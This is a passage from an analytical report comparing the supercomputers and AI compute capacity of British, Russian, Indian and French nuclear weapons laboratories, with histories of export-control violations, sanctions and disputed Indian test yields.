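That standard was undemanding in November 2023, the date of the latest ranking before that paper. TOP500 (2023) placed only two British machines in the world's top hundred, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh and Dawn in Cambridge, each at 19.5 petaflops on Linpack. The hundredth machine reached 7.8. Nvidia's Cambridge-1, at 9.7, is in England, but the ranking counts it as American because of its owner. A weapons computer of 10 petaflops would therefore have been the third fastest among ranked machines in the country, and one hardly larger than Vulcan could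 have fitted the ministry's phrase.

The phrase sets no upper limit either. If Valiant were the fastest computer in Britain, the ministry might be expected to say so, and the vaguer wording could therefore mean that Valiant runs below about 20 petaflops. But the ministry might also have chosen vague words to keep people from working out the speed by comparison. I would not put much weight on either reading.

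Even an exact Linpack figure for Valiant would not determine its AI capacity. The two ranked British machines, ARCHER2 and Dawn, are almost equal on Linpack, but for AI ARCHER2 is equivalent to about 50 H100s and Dawn to more than 800. This is because ARCHER2 has only ordinary processors, of the same generation as Vulcan's, while Dawn has Intel accelerators whose 16-bit peak is about sixteen times their double-precision peak.

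AWE's electricity use puts a rough limit on its computing. Its accounts show that its main sites bought 142,804 megawatt-hours in the year to March 2025, an average of 16 megawatts for everything there, including factories and laboratories. Frontier, the American machine that led the November 2023 ranking, drew nearly 23 megawatts alone, so AWE cannot be running a machine like it at those sites. Its leased offices used less than a tenth of a megawatt on average, too little for a large computer. AWE could still be using one in a commercial data centre that pays for the electricity itself, though that would be a surprising place for warhead calculations.

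In the first full year after the ministry disclosed Valiant, electricity purchases at the main sites averaged about 1.4 megawatts more than in the previous year. If a new computer caused the whole rise, it would reach 6 or 7 petaflops on Linpack with ordinary processors as efficient as those of the French EXA1-HF. With H100s as efficient as those in Barcelona's MareNostrum 5, it would reach about 75 petaflops, using some 2,400 accelerators. The rise may have nothing to do with computing, because purchases had fallen the year before and AWE is building and refitting across its sites. But if Valiant replaced older machines, its own consumption could exceed the increase.

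Whatever Valiant's speed, the ministry's description was soon out of date. By June 2025 the University of Bristol had a machine that TOP500 lists at 216.5 petaflops, eleven times as fast as ARCHER2. It is Britain's largest publicly known AI computer. It uses the same Nvidia superchips as the French weapons directorate's EXA1-HE, and its core count implies 5,040 of them, nearly twice as many as EXA1-HE has.

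### What AWE says about AI

In the only sentence about AI in its 2024–25 accounts, AWE says it is pursuing "numerous AI initiatives" in "product development and business effectiveness". The second category could be office software. Elsewhere in the accounts, AWE's "product" is what it delivers to the Defence Nuclear Organisation, the part of the ministry that buys its warheads. AI may therefore already have a role in warhead engineering, but "product development" could equally describe a tool that searches old drawings. The sentence about AI follows a description of a project to digitise engineering systems, some of which are still analogue.

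The only other public statement about AI on a particular AWE machine came from Peter Ungaro, then chief executive of Cray, Vulcan's vendor. He said that Vulcan's design would bring AI and data analysis into the same workload as simulation. Even without accelerators, Vulcan could run small AI models alongside physics codes, for example to replace a slow part of a calculation with a quick approximation.

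AWE sponsored around 100 doctoral students in science and engineering in 2024–25 and reported closer partnerships with universities and with the catapult centres, a network of British technology institutes. Academics and American weapons scientists use its Orion laser. The accounts do not link any of these arrangements to AI, but the arrangements let AWE draw on civilian expertise without opening its classified computers to outsiders.

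### How disclosure shrank

In 2006 AWE staff presented a paper at a conference of Cray users on how they had tested competing computers before buying one, and how some of those computers had performed. For more than a decade afterwards, suppliers announced AWE's purchases, naming the model and usually the chip. AWE also kept entering machines in the TOP500. In November 2022, TOP500 (2022) still listed Damson, in 172nd place, with its processor, core count and power consumption of 1.1 megawatts.

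The change seems to have begun with Vulcan. At ARCHER2's efficiency, a machine with Vulcan's peak of 7 petaflops would have scored about 5.3 petaflops on Linpack and ranked roughly 109th in that list. Damson is the only AWE machine between 101st and 200th place, so AWE probably never entered Vulcan, unless it ranked in the top hundred. Valiant seems to lack even a supplier's announcement.

The government has not explained the change. When Cray announced Vulcan, a consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs ran AWE under contract. In July 2021 AWE became a public body owned by the Ministry of Defence, with a chief executive who answers to the ministry's Chief of Defence Nuclear. This new ownership may have led to tighter control of publicity. Another possible reason is the start of work on a new warhead, since a computer's speed gives some indication of how detailed the simulations are.

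AWE's accounts have gone before Parliament since it came into public ownership, but their performance and risk sections name no computers. The balance sheet would not show one either, because the Ministry of Defence owns the infrastructure at AWE's sites. AWE records its infrastructure spending as a programme cost, within total revenue of £2.1 billion, and the ministry accounts for the assets.

In August 2026 the UK government published *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a booklet meant to give members of Parliament a general understanding of the deterrent. It puts spending on the warhead programme at £15 billion over the current Parliament and describes Astraea, but does not mention Valiant or supercomputing. The omission may only reflect the booklet's short length. In October 2025 France, which has a comparable arsenal to protect, let a CEA official tell other supercomputer operators how many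 nodes EXA1 has.

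## What is known about the computers at Sarov and Snezhinsk?

The latest published speed for a Russian weapons computer appears to be from March 2011, when VNIIEF started up a machine at Sarov with a peak of about one petaflop. The latest figure for VNIITF at Snezhinsk seems to be from 1996 and is for four American servers. Both laboratories have almost certainly acquired larger machines since. Their staff lecture and publish on supercomputing but do not say how fast their own computers are.

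### The petaflop machine of 2011

Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, runs VNIIEF in Sarov. *Russians Enter Petaflop Era with Rosatom Super*, citing the Russian news agency ITAR-TASS, reports that the Sarov machine had a peak of one petaflop and a sustained speed of 780 teraflops, presumably on Linpack. Softpedia (2011) pointed out that 78 per cent of peak is about what a machine with only ordinary processors should reach. It also reported that the result would have ranked 12th in the world, but that the owner kept the machine out of the TOP500 because of its secrecy.

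Nobody outside Russia seems to have checked the figures, but they are plausible. The Sarov machine was only about a quarter slower than France's Tera-100, from the year before, and much faster than Britain's Blackthorn. It was of very little use for AI. Like Britain's Vulcan, it would have had to use 32-bit arithmetic, making it equivalent to about two H100s.

### Engineers who mined Bitcoin at night

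In February 2018 VNIIEF reported an attempt to use its equipment "for personal needs, including so-called mining", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*. Mining means running repetitive calculations to earn a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) reported that the authorities had arrested several engineers. Gizmodo, citing the BBC, put the speed of the institute's supercomputer at one petaflop, which suggests it was the 2011 machine.

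The Sarov city court convicted three men. It fined Denis Baykov 450,000 rubles, about $7,000, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019). It gave Andrei Shatokhin a four-year suspended sentence. Andrei Rybkin got three years and three months in a penal colony, The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) reported. His offences were illegal access to computer information, breaking the rules for operating computers and spreading a harmful program.

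The institute had reported an attempt to mine cryptocurrency, but according to the court materials, the activity went on from May to September 2017, mostly at night and on computers that nobody else was using. The institute's supercomputers are on a network isolated from the internet. A miner earns nothing until the results reach the currency's public network, so the group would also have needed a way to get data out of the isolated network.

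The court put the damage at $17,700, according to The Moscow Times. If that was all for electricity at about six cents per kilowatt-hour (an assumed price), the group used about 300,000 kilowatt-hours in five months, an average of 80 kilowatts. A petaflop machine built from 2011 processors would draw two megawatts or more, so the miners would have used a few per cent of its power.

VNIIEF's internal controls therefore caught the misuse of a small share of the machine, but perhaps only after months. A large AI training run would be much harder to hide from colleagues, because it would occupy most of the machine for weeks while they waited their turn. The case is not evidence about work that management has approved, which staff would have no reason to report.

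### The exaflop that did not arrive

WordDisk's copy of Wikipedia's article on VNIIEF claims that the Sarov supercomputer was to reach one exaflop by 2018–2020. This looks like a garbled version of a national plan. In September 2011 Softpedia reported on a draft of the plan, which would cost 45 billion rubles, then about $1.5 billion, and included a machine of 10 to 15 petaflops in 2014–2015, one of 100 petaflops in 2017–2018 and one of an exaflop by 2020. Komkov (2012), in *Exascale Plans for Russia*, wrote that the plan was based on work by Rosatom and that the exaflop machine would need at least 50 megawatts. Komkov was an executive at T-Platforms, a Russian supercomputer maker that hoped to build the hardware. He did not say that the exaflop machine would be at Sarov.

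The best evidence that Sarov had no exaflop-class machine comes from Rashit Shagaliev, a deputy director of VNIIEF, the laboratory there. He told the governing body of the Russian Academy of Sciences that the institute was computing on petaflop-class machines, while full-scale modelling required exaflop-class ones. He was describing simulations of laser fusion and of materials under extreme compression, both of which are close to weapons physics. Popov (2021) recorded the discussion in *Опасное отставание в суперкомпьютерных технологиях необходимо преодолеть* ("The dangerous lag in supercomputer technologies must be overcome").

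He was also asking for more computing, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. "Petaflop class" could mean anything from one petaflop to several hundred. Another speaker, Nikolai Lukoyanov, who heads a mathematics institute in the Urals, said that nobody in Russia had yet worked with a 30-petaflop machine. He may not have known about classified machines, but if he was right, Sarov's largest computer in 2021 was slower than the French EXA1-HF.

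Efficient numerical methods may partly make up for slower computers in weapons simulations. At the same meeting Vladimir Betelin, another academician, described methods that join exact solutions on a coarse grid instead of using very small cells. Soviet scientists first used these methods in the 1950s, in calculations for thermonuclear weapons. On one class of problems, his colleagues had reduced the grid size and the required computing speed by a factor of 10 to 100 without losing accuracy. He did not claim that this works for simulating a whole warhead.

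More recent statements from VNIIEF still give no speed for its own machines. *Актуальные задачи развития технологии высокопроизводительных вычислений* ("Current tasks in developing high-performance computing technology"), a conference talk from September 2025 (Shagaliev and Grebennikov, 2025), puts Russia's share of the TOP500 at 0.6 per cent of a total of about 11,700 petaflops. Russia's ranked machines therefore have a combined speed of roughly 70 petaflops, less than that of France's EXA1-HE alone. This figure excludes unranked machines, which presumably include all those at Sarov and Snezhinsk.

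In April 2025 President Putin told the government to consider creating a national supercomputer centre. In March 2026 the government published a roadmap for supercomputers and AI algorithms that involves Rosatom, Moscow State University and several other bodies, according to the news report *Мишустин утвердил дорожную карту по суперкомпьютерам* (2026). Given what happened to the 2011 plan, the new roadmap is poor evidence of future capacity.

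### What Sarov supplies to industry

VNIIEF says much more about its products than about its own computers. The main one is Logos, a software package that simulates airflow, heat, the strength of structures and the burning of explosives. In 2013 Rosatom announced in *"Proryv" in 3D* that VNIIEF would supply Logos to industry from 2015. By the time of the 2025 talk, it was installed at 8,557 workplaces in 283 organisations, and at 80 universities. Customers include the aircraft maker Sukhoi and several missile manufacturers. Special versions model shaped-charge munitions and underwater missiles, among other things.

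The institute also develops parts of the supercomputers. Shagaliev and Grebennikov said that more than 200 supercomputers run its secure operating system, Aramid, which they called the only one in Russia for processing protected information on such machines. Most of these are probably small computers at companies and design offices, because no weapons laboratory needs that many. In 2021 Shagaliev mentioned a small type of machine made from Russian components, with two medium-sized types soon to follow, but he gave no speeds.

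VNIIEF also makes a network that links the nodes of a supercomputer. The version in use since 2015 carries 40 gigabits per second. A prototype of its successor, which would carry 200 to 300 gigabits per second and match the networks of most foreign supercomputers, was due in 2025. AI training slows down on a poor network, so a working successor would remove one obstacle to a large Russian AI cluster, but the shortage of accelerators would remain.

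Both weapons laboratories are on the 2025 talk's list of centres that provide computing to Russian industry. VNIIEF wants to join these centres into a single system. At least some of the computers at Sarov and Snezhinsk therefore serve outside customers, much as CEA's shared defence centre does in France, although these customers may be designing missiles.

### Small AI projects, as far as anyone can tell

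The AI work that VNIIEF describes is specialised. Logos can use a type of neural network to build a fast approximation of a slow simulation, which helps engineers try many design variants. The laboratory is also leading development of photonic coprocessors, which calculate with laser light and are meant to process images, radar and sonar data. One prototype uses up to 40 watts and handles up to 100 images per second. It recognised up to 95 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard beginner's test on which simple programs on ordinary computers score higher.

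VNIIEF's planned hybrid machine would combine a conventional part of up to one petaflop with a photonic part of up to 100 "exaops", or 10²⁰ operations per second. The photonic figure counts analogue operations for a narrow class of tasks, and devices of this type normally run neural networks already trained on another computer. Including the 100 exaops in Russia's AI training capacity would therefore greatly overstate it.

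Sarov also has an open research centre, the National Centre for Physics and Mathematics. Its construction needed 27 billion rubles for 2024–2027, compared with 5 billion planned in 2021 (CNews, *Российский центр создания альтернативной электроники будет стоить 27 миллиардов*, 2024). A branch of Moscow State University there offers courses in supercomputing (Bisikalo, 2025). In August 2025 the centre held a school on supercomputer architectures for more than 50 students and young researchers (Медиацентр атомной промышленности, *В НЦФМ прошла III всероссийская школа «Центр исследования архитектур суперкомпьютеров»*, 2025).

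In a January 2026 presentation of the centre's research programme on AI and big data, Kalyaev (2026) described radiation-resistant AI chips that store data in memristors, components whose electrical resistance records a value. The chips are made with a 0.35-micrometre process, a technology of the mid-1990s, and each memory bank holds up to 32 kilobits. An H100 has about twenty million times as much memory as one bank. Such chips could be useful in a satellite or a reactor, but not for training a language model.

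None of this rules out a secret project with ordinary accelerators. VNIIEF's public talks on supercomputing have mentioned AI for years, mainly as something engineers are building into their products. In his 2022 keynote, Shagaliev gave that as a reason industry needs more simulation, and the 2025 talk repeated it word for word.

### Snezhinsk

VNIITF, in Snezhinsk, mainly developed warheads for submarine-launched missiles, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). No speed, chip count or supplier is publicly known for any current supercomputer there, and there is no public account of large-scale AI work at the site.

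VNIITF staff do publish on how to build such machines. In *Typical HPC System Architecture for Numerical Simulation*, Mokshin, Ignatyev and colleagues (2025) drew on years of experience building supercomputers for Russian enterprises. They recommend dividing a large machine into blocks of 80 to 120 nodes, each with a server that starts the nodes over the network and checks them for faults. Their formula for peak speed has no term for accelerators, which they describe as an optional addition that can work well in some cases. This suggests that their typical machine has only ordinary processors, but a general paper is weak evidence about the computers in Snezhinsk.

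In a lecture at VNIITF's winter school in February 2024, Karpeev (2024) gave node counts and power consumption for the leading American, Japanese and European machines, and called nodes with accelerators the main trend. He ended by recommending VNIITF as one of the best places in Russia for advanced supercomputing, but gave no figures for any computer there.

### The American computers of 1996

The best-documented purchases by either laboratory were illegal under American law. On 13 January 1997, Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, said at a press conference that his ministry had acquired five American supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) identified four of them as Silicon Graphics servers at Snezhinsk, worth $650,000. The fifth was an IBM system at Sarov, which Russian officials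 called ten times as powerful as anything Russia had used before.

Export rules then measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The four servers together were rated at more than 4,400 MTOPS and the IBM system at 10,000, very roughly ten gigaflops. The Clinton administration had loosened the rules in October 1995, allowing companies to sell Russia computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence if the buyer was civilian and the work was unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. The seller was responsible for checking that the sale met both conditions.

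Silicon Graphics relied on a statement that the servers would model water pollution from radioactive substances. It said it had not known that Chelyabinsk-70, the old name for Snezhinsk, was a nuclear site. But the Commerce Department's 1995 guide for exporters listed the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. In 2003 the company pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay a fine of $1 million. It also paid $182,000 to settle civil charges, some of which concerned other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency.

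IBM's Russian subsidiary had more warning, because it had applied for a licence to sell Sarov a different model in February 1996 and the department refused in mid-October. By then the subsidiary had sold the laboratory 16 computers through two Russian intermediaries, and it sold another in November. Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998) put the price of all 17 at $2.1 million. These 17 computers were probably the single "system" that Mikhailov had announced.

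IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. pleaded guilty to 17 counts and admitted it had reason to believe the computers would be used for nuclear-weapons work, according to the Justice Department statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998). It paid the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million and a civil penalty of $171,000. The government also denied it export privileges for two years but suspended the denial (Bureau of Industry and Security, *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports*, 1998). One intermediary, Jet Info Systems, later paid $40,000 to settle allegations that it had shipped computers from Germany to Sarov through the Netherlands (*Fines Assessed for Illegal Transshipment of Computers to Russia*, 2002).

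Russia at first refused to return 16 of the IBM computers and said it did not know where the seventeenth was. It also said American negotiators had promised it supercomputers for signing the test-ban treaty, but Washington denied this. In 1999 the two governments compromised, and the 16 computers moved from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*, but the settlement did not account for the seventeenth.

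The case against IBM began only after Minister Mikhailov announced the sales at a press conference. The United States punished the sales under its export controls, but the controls had not prevented them, and American officials might not have discovered them without his announcement.

### What the sanctions since 2022 have changed

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of semiconductors, computers and telecommunications equipment to all of Russia, for civilian as well as military use (*How Russia is evading sanctions to get the computer chips it needs*). Even before then, the weapons laboratories could not legally buy powerful American computers. The restrictions affect them mainly because Russian companies and universities can no longer legally buy such equipment either, which leaves less of it in the country to divert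 to the laboratories.

The restrictions also affect Russian-designed processors. Taiwan's TSMC was going to manufacture the Elbrus and Baikal chips but turned down the contracts because of sanctions, according to The Insider. Shagaliev and Grebennikov complained in 2025 that sanctions limited access to foreign factories, at a time when supercomputer processors require 2-to-5-nanometre manufacturing processes. VNIIEF has adapted Logos to run on Elbrus, so the software could move to Russian chips if there were enough of them. Russia can replace a supercomputer's operating system, simulation software and perhaps its network, but it has no domestic substitute for a modern AI accelerator.

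Foreign chips still reach Russia. It imported more than $1.7 billion worth in the first nine months of 2023, according to customs data seen by Bloomberg and relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Russia buys chips from Intel, AMD, and others to fuel war efforts*. Bloomberg's *Russia's Military Found Surprisingly Simple Way to Buy US Chips* (2024) described a supply chain that still supplied the armed forces with American components. The Insider found that servers sold as Russian-made contain Intel and AMD processors. None of these reports links a shipment to Sarov or Snezhinsk, and most of the chips were probably far simpler than an AI accelerator.

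At least a few advanced accelerators have reached Russia. In July 2025 the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international physics centre at Dubna, added 16 Nvidia H100s to its Govorun supercomputer, bringing its peak to 2.2 petaflops (JINR's *Performance of Govorun Supercomputer for AI tasks increased by more than third* (2025)). The H100 went on sale after the sanctions began. If a civilian institute could get 16 and announce it, VNIIEF could probably get at least as many.

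Moscow State University's AI machine, MSU-270, gives an idea of what a larger Russian purchase looks like. Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* reported that the university claimed 400 "AI petaflops" from about 100 unnamed accelerators. That is four petaflops per accelerator, which matches what Nvidia advertises for an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 100 such chips reach about 100 petaflops, a quarter of the claim. The university does not seem to have published a Linpack result for MSU-270. Its older main machine was listed in the Russian supercomputer ranking of September 2018 with a Linpack result of 2.48 petaflops out of a peak of 4.95. That result is about three times the speed that ITAR-TASS reported for Sarov in 2011.

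## What computing do India's strategic programmes hold?

India's weapons laboratory, BARC, has announced the speeds of its supercomputers since the 1990s, while the Russian laboratories have mostly kept theirs secret. BARC's latest published figure is from 2019, when Anupam-Atulya reached about 1.3 petaflops on Linpack. France's main weapons computer was nine times as fast at the time. For AI work, Anupam-Atulya would match at most a few dozen H100s. India may have other machines for classified work, so this figure is a minimum for BARC, not a total for India's strategic programmes.

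### Who builds what

BARC, part of the Department of Atomic Energy, designs India's warheads. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), part of the Ministry of Defence, builds the missiles that carry them. The two carried out the 1998 nuclear tests together.

In practice their work overlaps. In *Founder's Day Address*, Basu (2014), then BARC's director, listed the centre's recent defence work, which included testing the reactor core of the submarine Arihant, making a seeker that guides the BrahMos missile, and programming a tablet computer that the armed forces can use to assess the impact of a nuclear strike. He did not mention warhead design. The speech also covered a way to preserve litchis and shorter waiting times for patients at BARC's medical centre.

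BARC's computers serve a similarly wide range of users, including reactor physicists, chemists and engineers who study fluid flow. Warhead designers may share these machines or have separate ones, so BARC's total computing capacity can't be used to estimate the weapons programme's share, whereas CEA-DAM's total gives a rough estimate for the French programme.

### An embargo older than the 1998 tests

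The United States began refusing to sell India supercomputers long before the sanctions that followed the 1998 tests. In a December 2000 newsletter, BARC complained that sanctions had always made it hard to buy even ordinary high-speed computers. India bought only one American supercomputer in the 1980s, a Cray X-MP for weather forecasting, and the government had to promise that no other organisation would use it.

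India responded with several projects. In 1987 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune to build a national supercomputer. DRDO created a laboratory, the Advanced Numerical Research and Analysis Group (ANURAG), in Hyderabad in 1988. BARC at first planned to use what the others built. After two or three years none of their machines met its needs, so in 1990 it decided to build its own.

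All of this happened before 1998, so that year's sanctions can only have reinforced an existing Indian policy. The embargo also shaped how officials described the later machines. Deccan Herald's *DAE unveils supercomputer* reports that Srikumar Banerjee, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 2009 to 2012, recalled an "embargo against us" when he inaugurated another of the department's computers.

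BARC and DRDO got around the embargo with parallel computing. The Cray relied on custom-built electronics that India could not buy or easily copy. A parallel computer divides a problem among many ordinary processors, which were much easier to get. DRDO's machine, called PACE, was designed to have 128 processors. Its engineers included Neelakantan and Ghosh. Neelakantan had come to DRDO in 1987 from an atomic-energy laboratory at Kalpakkam, so the two organisations shared expertise from the start.

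PACE is no guide to what DRDO has now. By 2020 ANURAG was no longer a separate laboratory, and its staff had moved to other DRDO laboratories in Hyderabad, Bangalore and Delhi. Any current machines are probably spread across several sites.

### From four processors to a petaflop

BARC finished the first Anupam in December 1991. It had four Intel i860 processors with a combined peak of 320 megaflops (millions of operations per second), but it reached only 30 on users' programs. Most of the later work went into getting the processors to work together. In one set of Linpack tests, ten processors using BARC's own message-passing software ran 7.6 times as fast as one, compared with 4.9 times using a standard package.

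The table shows the published speeds converted to teraflops. The early figures measure sustained speed on various programs, so they are not strictly comparable with the Linpack results.

| Machine | Year | Processors | Speed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anupam-860/4 | 1991 | 4 Intel i860 | 0.00003 | sustained |
| Anupam-Alpha/10 | 1998 | 10 Alpha nodes | 0.0015 | sustained |
| Anupam-Pentium III/16 | 2000 | 16 Pentium III | 0.0035 | sustained |
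| Anupam-Adhya | 2010–11 | 4,608 cores | 47 | Linpack |
| Anupam-Aggra | by 2014 | 8,160 cores, 80 GPUs | 109 | sustained |
| Anupam-Aganya | 2016 | 6,440 cores plus GPUs | 270 | unstated |
| Anupam-Atulya | 2019 | not found | 1,350 | Linpack |

BARC's machine of 2000 was made of 16 personal computers and a network switch. BARC called it the fastest supercomputer then operating in India and noted that several vendors sold the parts cheaply. An embargo on supercomputers had little effect once a laboratory could assemble one from office equipment. BARC did not need Cray, but it still depended on American industry because the processors were American designs.

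BARC also supplied Anupam computers to other institutions. In 1999 it built one for the weather centre that had been using the restricted Cray. Others went to the Vikram Sarabhai Space Centre, which develops India's space rockets, and to the Aeronautical Development Agency, which designs its fighter aircraft.

France's lead over India has varied. Tera-100 was about 22 times as fast as Adhya in 2010, and Tera-1000-2 was about nine times as fast as Atulya in 2019. The newer half of EXA1 is 67 times as fast as Atulya, but that compares a French machine from 2024–25 with an Indian one from 2019.

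BARC had been introducing a new machine every three or four years, so a successor to Atulya would be due by now. BARC's directors named no such machine in their annual reviews of its work, BARC's *Founder’s Day* (2024) and BARC's *Founder’s Day Address 2025* (2025). A new machine could have arrived between 2019 and 2024, or without an announcement. The speeches present highlights chosen for a ceremony, and the centre has many other achievements to report.

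### How much AI could Atulya do?

BARC has used GPUs since at least 2014, but in small numbers. Neither Aggra nor Aganya, two of its machines, would match one Nvidia H100 for AI. Aggra's 80 GPUs had 512 cores each, which matches an Nvidia design from before the company added special units for AI. Descriptions of Aganya mention 20 GPUs with 9,984 cores each. That is exactly twice the number on Nvidia's K80 card, and no single product of 2016 had that many, so the machine probably had 40 K80s.

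Atulya is harder to judge. BARC's director announced it in the October 2019 *Founder's Day Address* as the first Anupam machine to pass one petaflop. *Electronics Instrumentation & Computers*, an undated BARC web page, gives its Linpack performance as 1.35 petaflops. Neither source names the chips.

The date still allows a rough upper limit. Nvidia's best accelerator in 2019 was the V100, whose 16-bit speed is about 16 times its double-precision speed. If V100s provided nearly all of Atulya's speed, and the machine reached two-thirds of its peak on Linpack, it would contain about 260 of them and match about 33 H100s. With only ordinary processors, it would match about four H100s.

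BARC lists machine learning and deep learning among its fields of research. One published result is an artificial protein, designed with AI tools, that binds to a protein of the Covid-19 virus. Such work can be done on a few GPUs, and there is no public sign that BARC is training large models.

### What the end of the American listing permits

In January 2025 the United States removed BARC from its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters may supply only under special licensing rules. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had announced the plan in New Delhi on 6 January, The Wire reported. The United States had started easing its restrictions on India years earlier, and took several DRDO and space-agency units off the list in 2011.

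The Commerce Department explained the change in the Federal Register (2025). Previously, an exporter needed a licence to send BARC any item subject to American export rules, whatever the intended use. Now the exporter needs one only if it knows, or has reason to know, that BARC will use the item for certain nuclear purposes, including nuclear explosives and nuclear work outside international safeguards. The department cited cooperation on energy and critical minerals and did not mention computing. India's unsafeguarded reactors and its reprocessing, enrichment and heavy-water plants remained on the list.

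BARC can therefore buy an American GPU server for protein research without the licence that its listing used to require, though it would still need one to buy the same server for simulating warheads. This distinction is hard to apply to a shared supercomputer, since the buyer can truthfully describe a civilian use and later run other programs. Silicon Graphics relied on a buyer's statement of civilian use when it sold servers to Snezhinsk in 1996. India's plan to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities does not solve the problem either, because one computer can serve both kinds of work.

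Separate American controls on advanced AI chips remained after the delisting. A rule that the United States issued the same week would have limited India's imports of these chips, but in May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The old listing had not kept GPUs out of BARC, which installed both Aggra and Aganya while the listing was in force.

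### Did the 1998 tests yield enough data?

India has few test results to check its simulations against. In May 1998 the government said it had carried out the last tests of the series to generate data for better computer simulation. Whether it got enough data depends mainly on a thermonuclear device it exploded on 11 May. BARC put the yield at 45 kilotons, in line with the design.

K. Santhanam, who had coordinated DRDO's part in the tests, said in 2009 that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of the claimed 45 kilotons. He argued that an explosion of that size should have left a much larger crater than the smaller fission device fired the same day, but the thermonuclear device had not. Several foreign seismologists had already doubted the official figures. The American seismologist Terry Wallace estimated that all of that day's explosions together yielded 10 to 15 kilotons, while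 the official total was about 60. P. K. Iyengar, a former head of both BARC and the Atomic Energy Commission, also suspected that the fusion fuel had burned only partly.

R. Chidambaram and Anil Kakodkar, who led the Atomic Energy Commission and BARC at the time of the tests, rejected this. Their main evidence was radioactive material in rock samples from the site, which they said confirmed the yield. They attributed the small crater to the depth of the device and the type of rock around it. BARC scientists had also argued that seismic waves from the simultaneous explosions partly cancelled each other out, making the total look smaller at distant stations. On this view, India can design weapons of up to about 200 kilotons without testing again.

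The rock samples are potentially the best evidence, but outsiders cannot fully check the analysis without secret details of the device. The seismic estimates are easier to check and mostly favour the critics. Even if Chidambaram and Kakodkar are right, India has only one successful thermonuclear test to check its codes against, whereas France carried out some 200 nuclear tests and still chose warheads that were comparatively easy to predict. If Santhanam is right, the measurements could still help BARC find the mistake, but the corrected design would be untested. There is less doubt about fission warheads, because neither side disputes that the fission device worked.

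Atulya is about 900,000 times as fast as the best Anupam of March 1998, but a faster computer cannot settle the argument because it does not correct a wrong model of fusion burning.

### India's civilian machines

India's main civilian programme, the National Supercomputing Mission, had 37 machines with a combined speed of 40 petaflops and more than 10,000 users in August 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). In March 2026, New India Samachar's *India’s Supercomputer Capability, So AI Can Provide Quick Solutions* (2026) still listed 37 machines, with a combined 39 petaflops. Their combined speed is less than a fifth of the peak speed of France's EXA1.

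Some of these machines are much better suited to AI than anything BARC has announced. A government list for the Parliament of India rates C-DAC's National AI Facility at 6.5 petaflops and 210 "AI" petaflops. Both figures match 336 Nvidia A100s if the larger one assumes that the chips skip zeros in their calculations, as Moscow State University's figure for MSU-270 appears to. In 16-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros, the facility is equivalent to about 105 H100s.

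By 2023 C-DAC had a larger A100 machine, AIRAWAT, which TOP500 lists with 81,344 cores. Each server counts as 992 cores, made up of 128 processor cores and 108 processing blocks in each of its eight A100s. AIRAWAT therefore has 82 servers and 656 A100s, equivalent to about 200 H100s. It probably includes the earlier facility, so the two should not be added. In June 2026 TOP500 ranked another new C-DAC machine 246th, and its core count and peak speed imply 600 to 660 A100s. C-DAC was also planning a 20-petaflop machine in 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau.

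Civilian owners also publish more about their chips. The National Supercomputing Mission's *PARAM Rudra GMRT, Pune* lists 90 A100 accelerators in a computer that serves a radio telescope, equivalent to 28 H100s and close to the upper estimate for Atulya. The Institute for Plasma Research, a fusion laboratory under the Department of Atomic Energy, has had a one-petaflop machine since July 2019 and uses it partly for AI, according to the institute's *Scientific Computing and Applications*.

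A much larger supply comes from the IndiaAI Mission, through which the government subsidises the rental of GPUs from private cloud companies. By late 2025 the government counted more than 38,000 GPUs in the pool. They vary in type, so this is not a count of H100-equivalents, but the pool is still hundreds of times larger than Atulya.

The Department of Science and Technology describes the users of the National Supercomputing Mission as universities, researchers, small companies and startups, which leaves open whether weapons laboratories are among them. Warhead calculations are secret, so the mission's machines and commercial clouds would both be poorly suited to them. Secrecy would hinder AI work less, because a laboratory could train a general-purpose model on public text in a civilian data centre and add classified material later on its own computers.

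## Could these machines train or run a frontier AI model?

None of the documented computers at the five laboratories could train a model that rivals the best commercial models of 2026. France's EXA1-HE could supply the computing power for one strong but second-rank model in about three months, if CEA-DAM stopped nearly all its other work on the machine. Running a model that someone else has trained takes far less hardware, and a few servers would be enough to start.

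The table lists the largest machine with a published speed at each laboratory.

| Laboratory and machine | Date | FP64 speed (petaflops) | Chips | H100-equivalents | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA-DAM: EXA1-HE | 2024–25 | 90.8 (Linpack) | 2,688 Nvidia GH200 | about 2,700 | high, though the chip count is inferred | Wiber |
| AWE: Vulcan | 2019 | over 7 (measure unstated) | AMD EPYC | at most 14 | high for this machine, low for AWE today | DCD |
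| VNIIEF: unnamed | 2011 | 0.78 (sustained) | probably ordinary processors | about 2 | low | ITAR-TASS |
| VNIITF | none since 1996 | not found | not found | not found | none | none |
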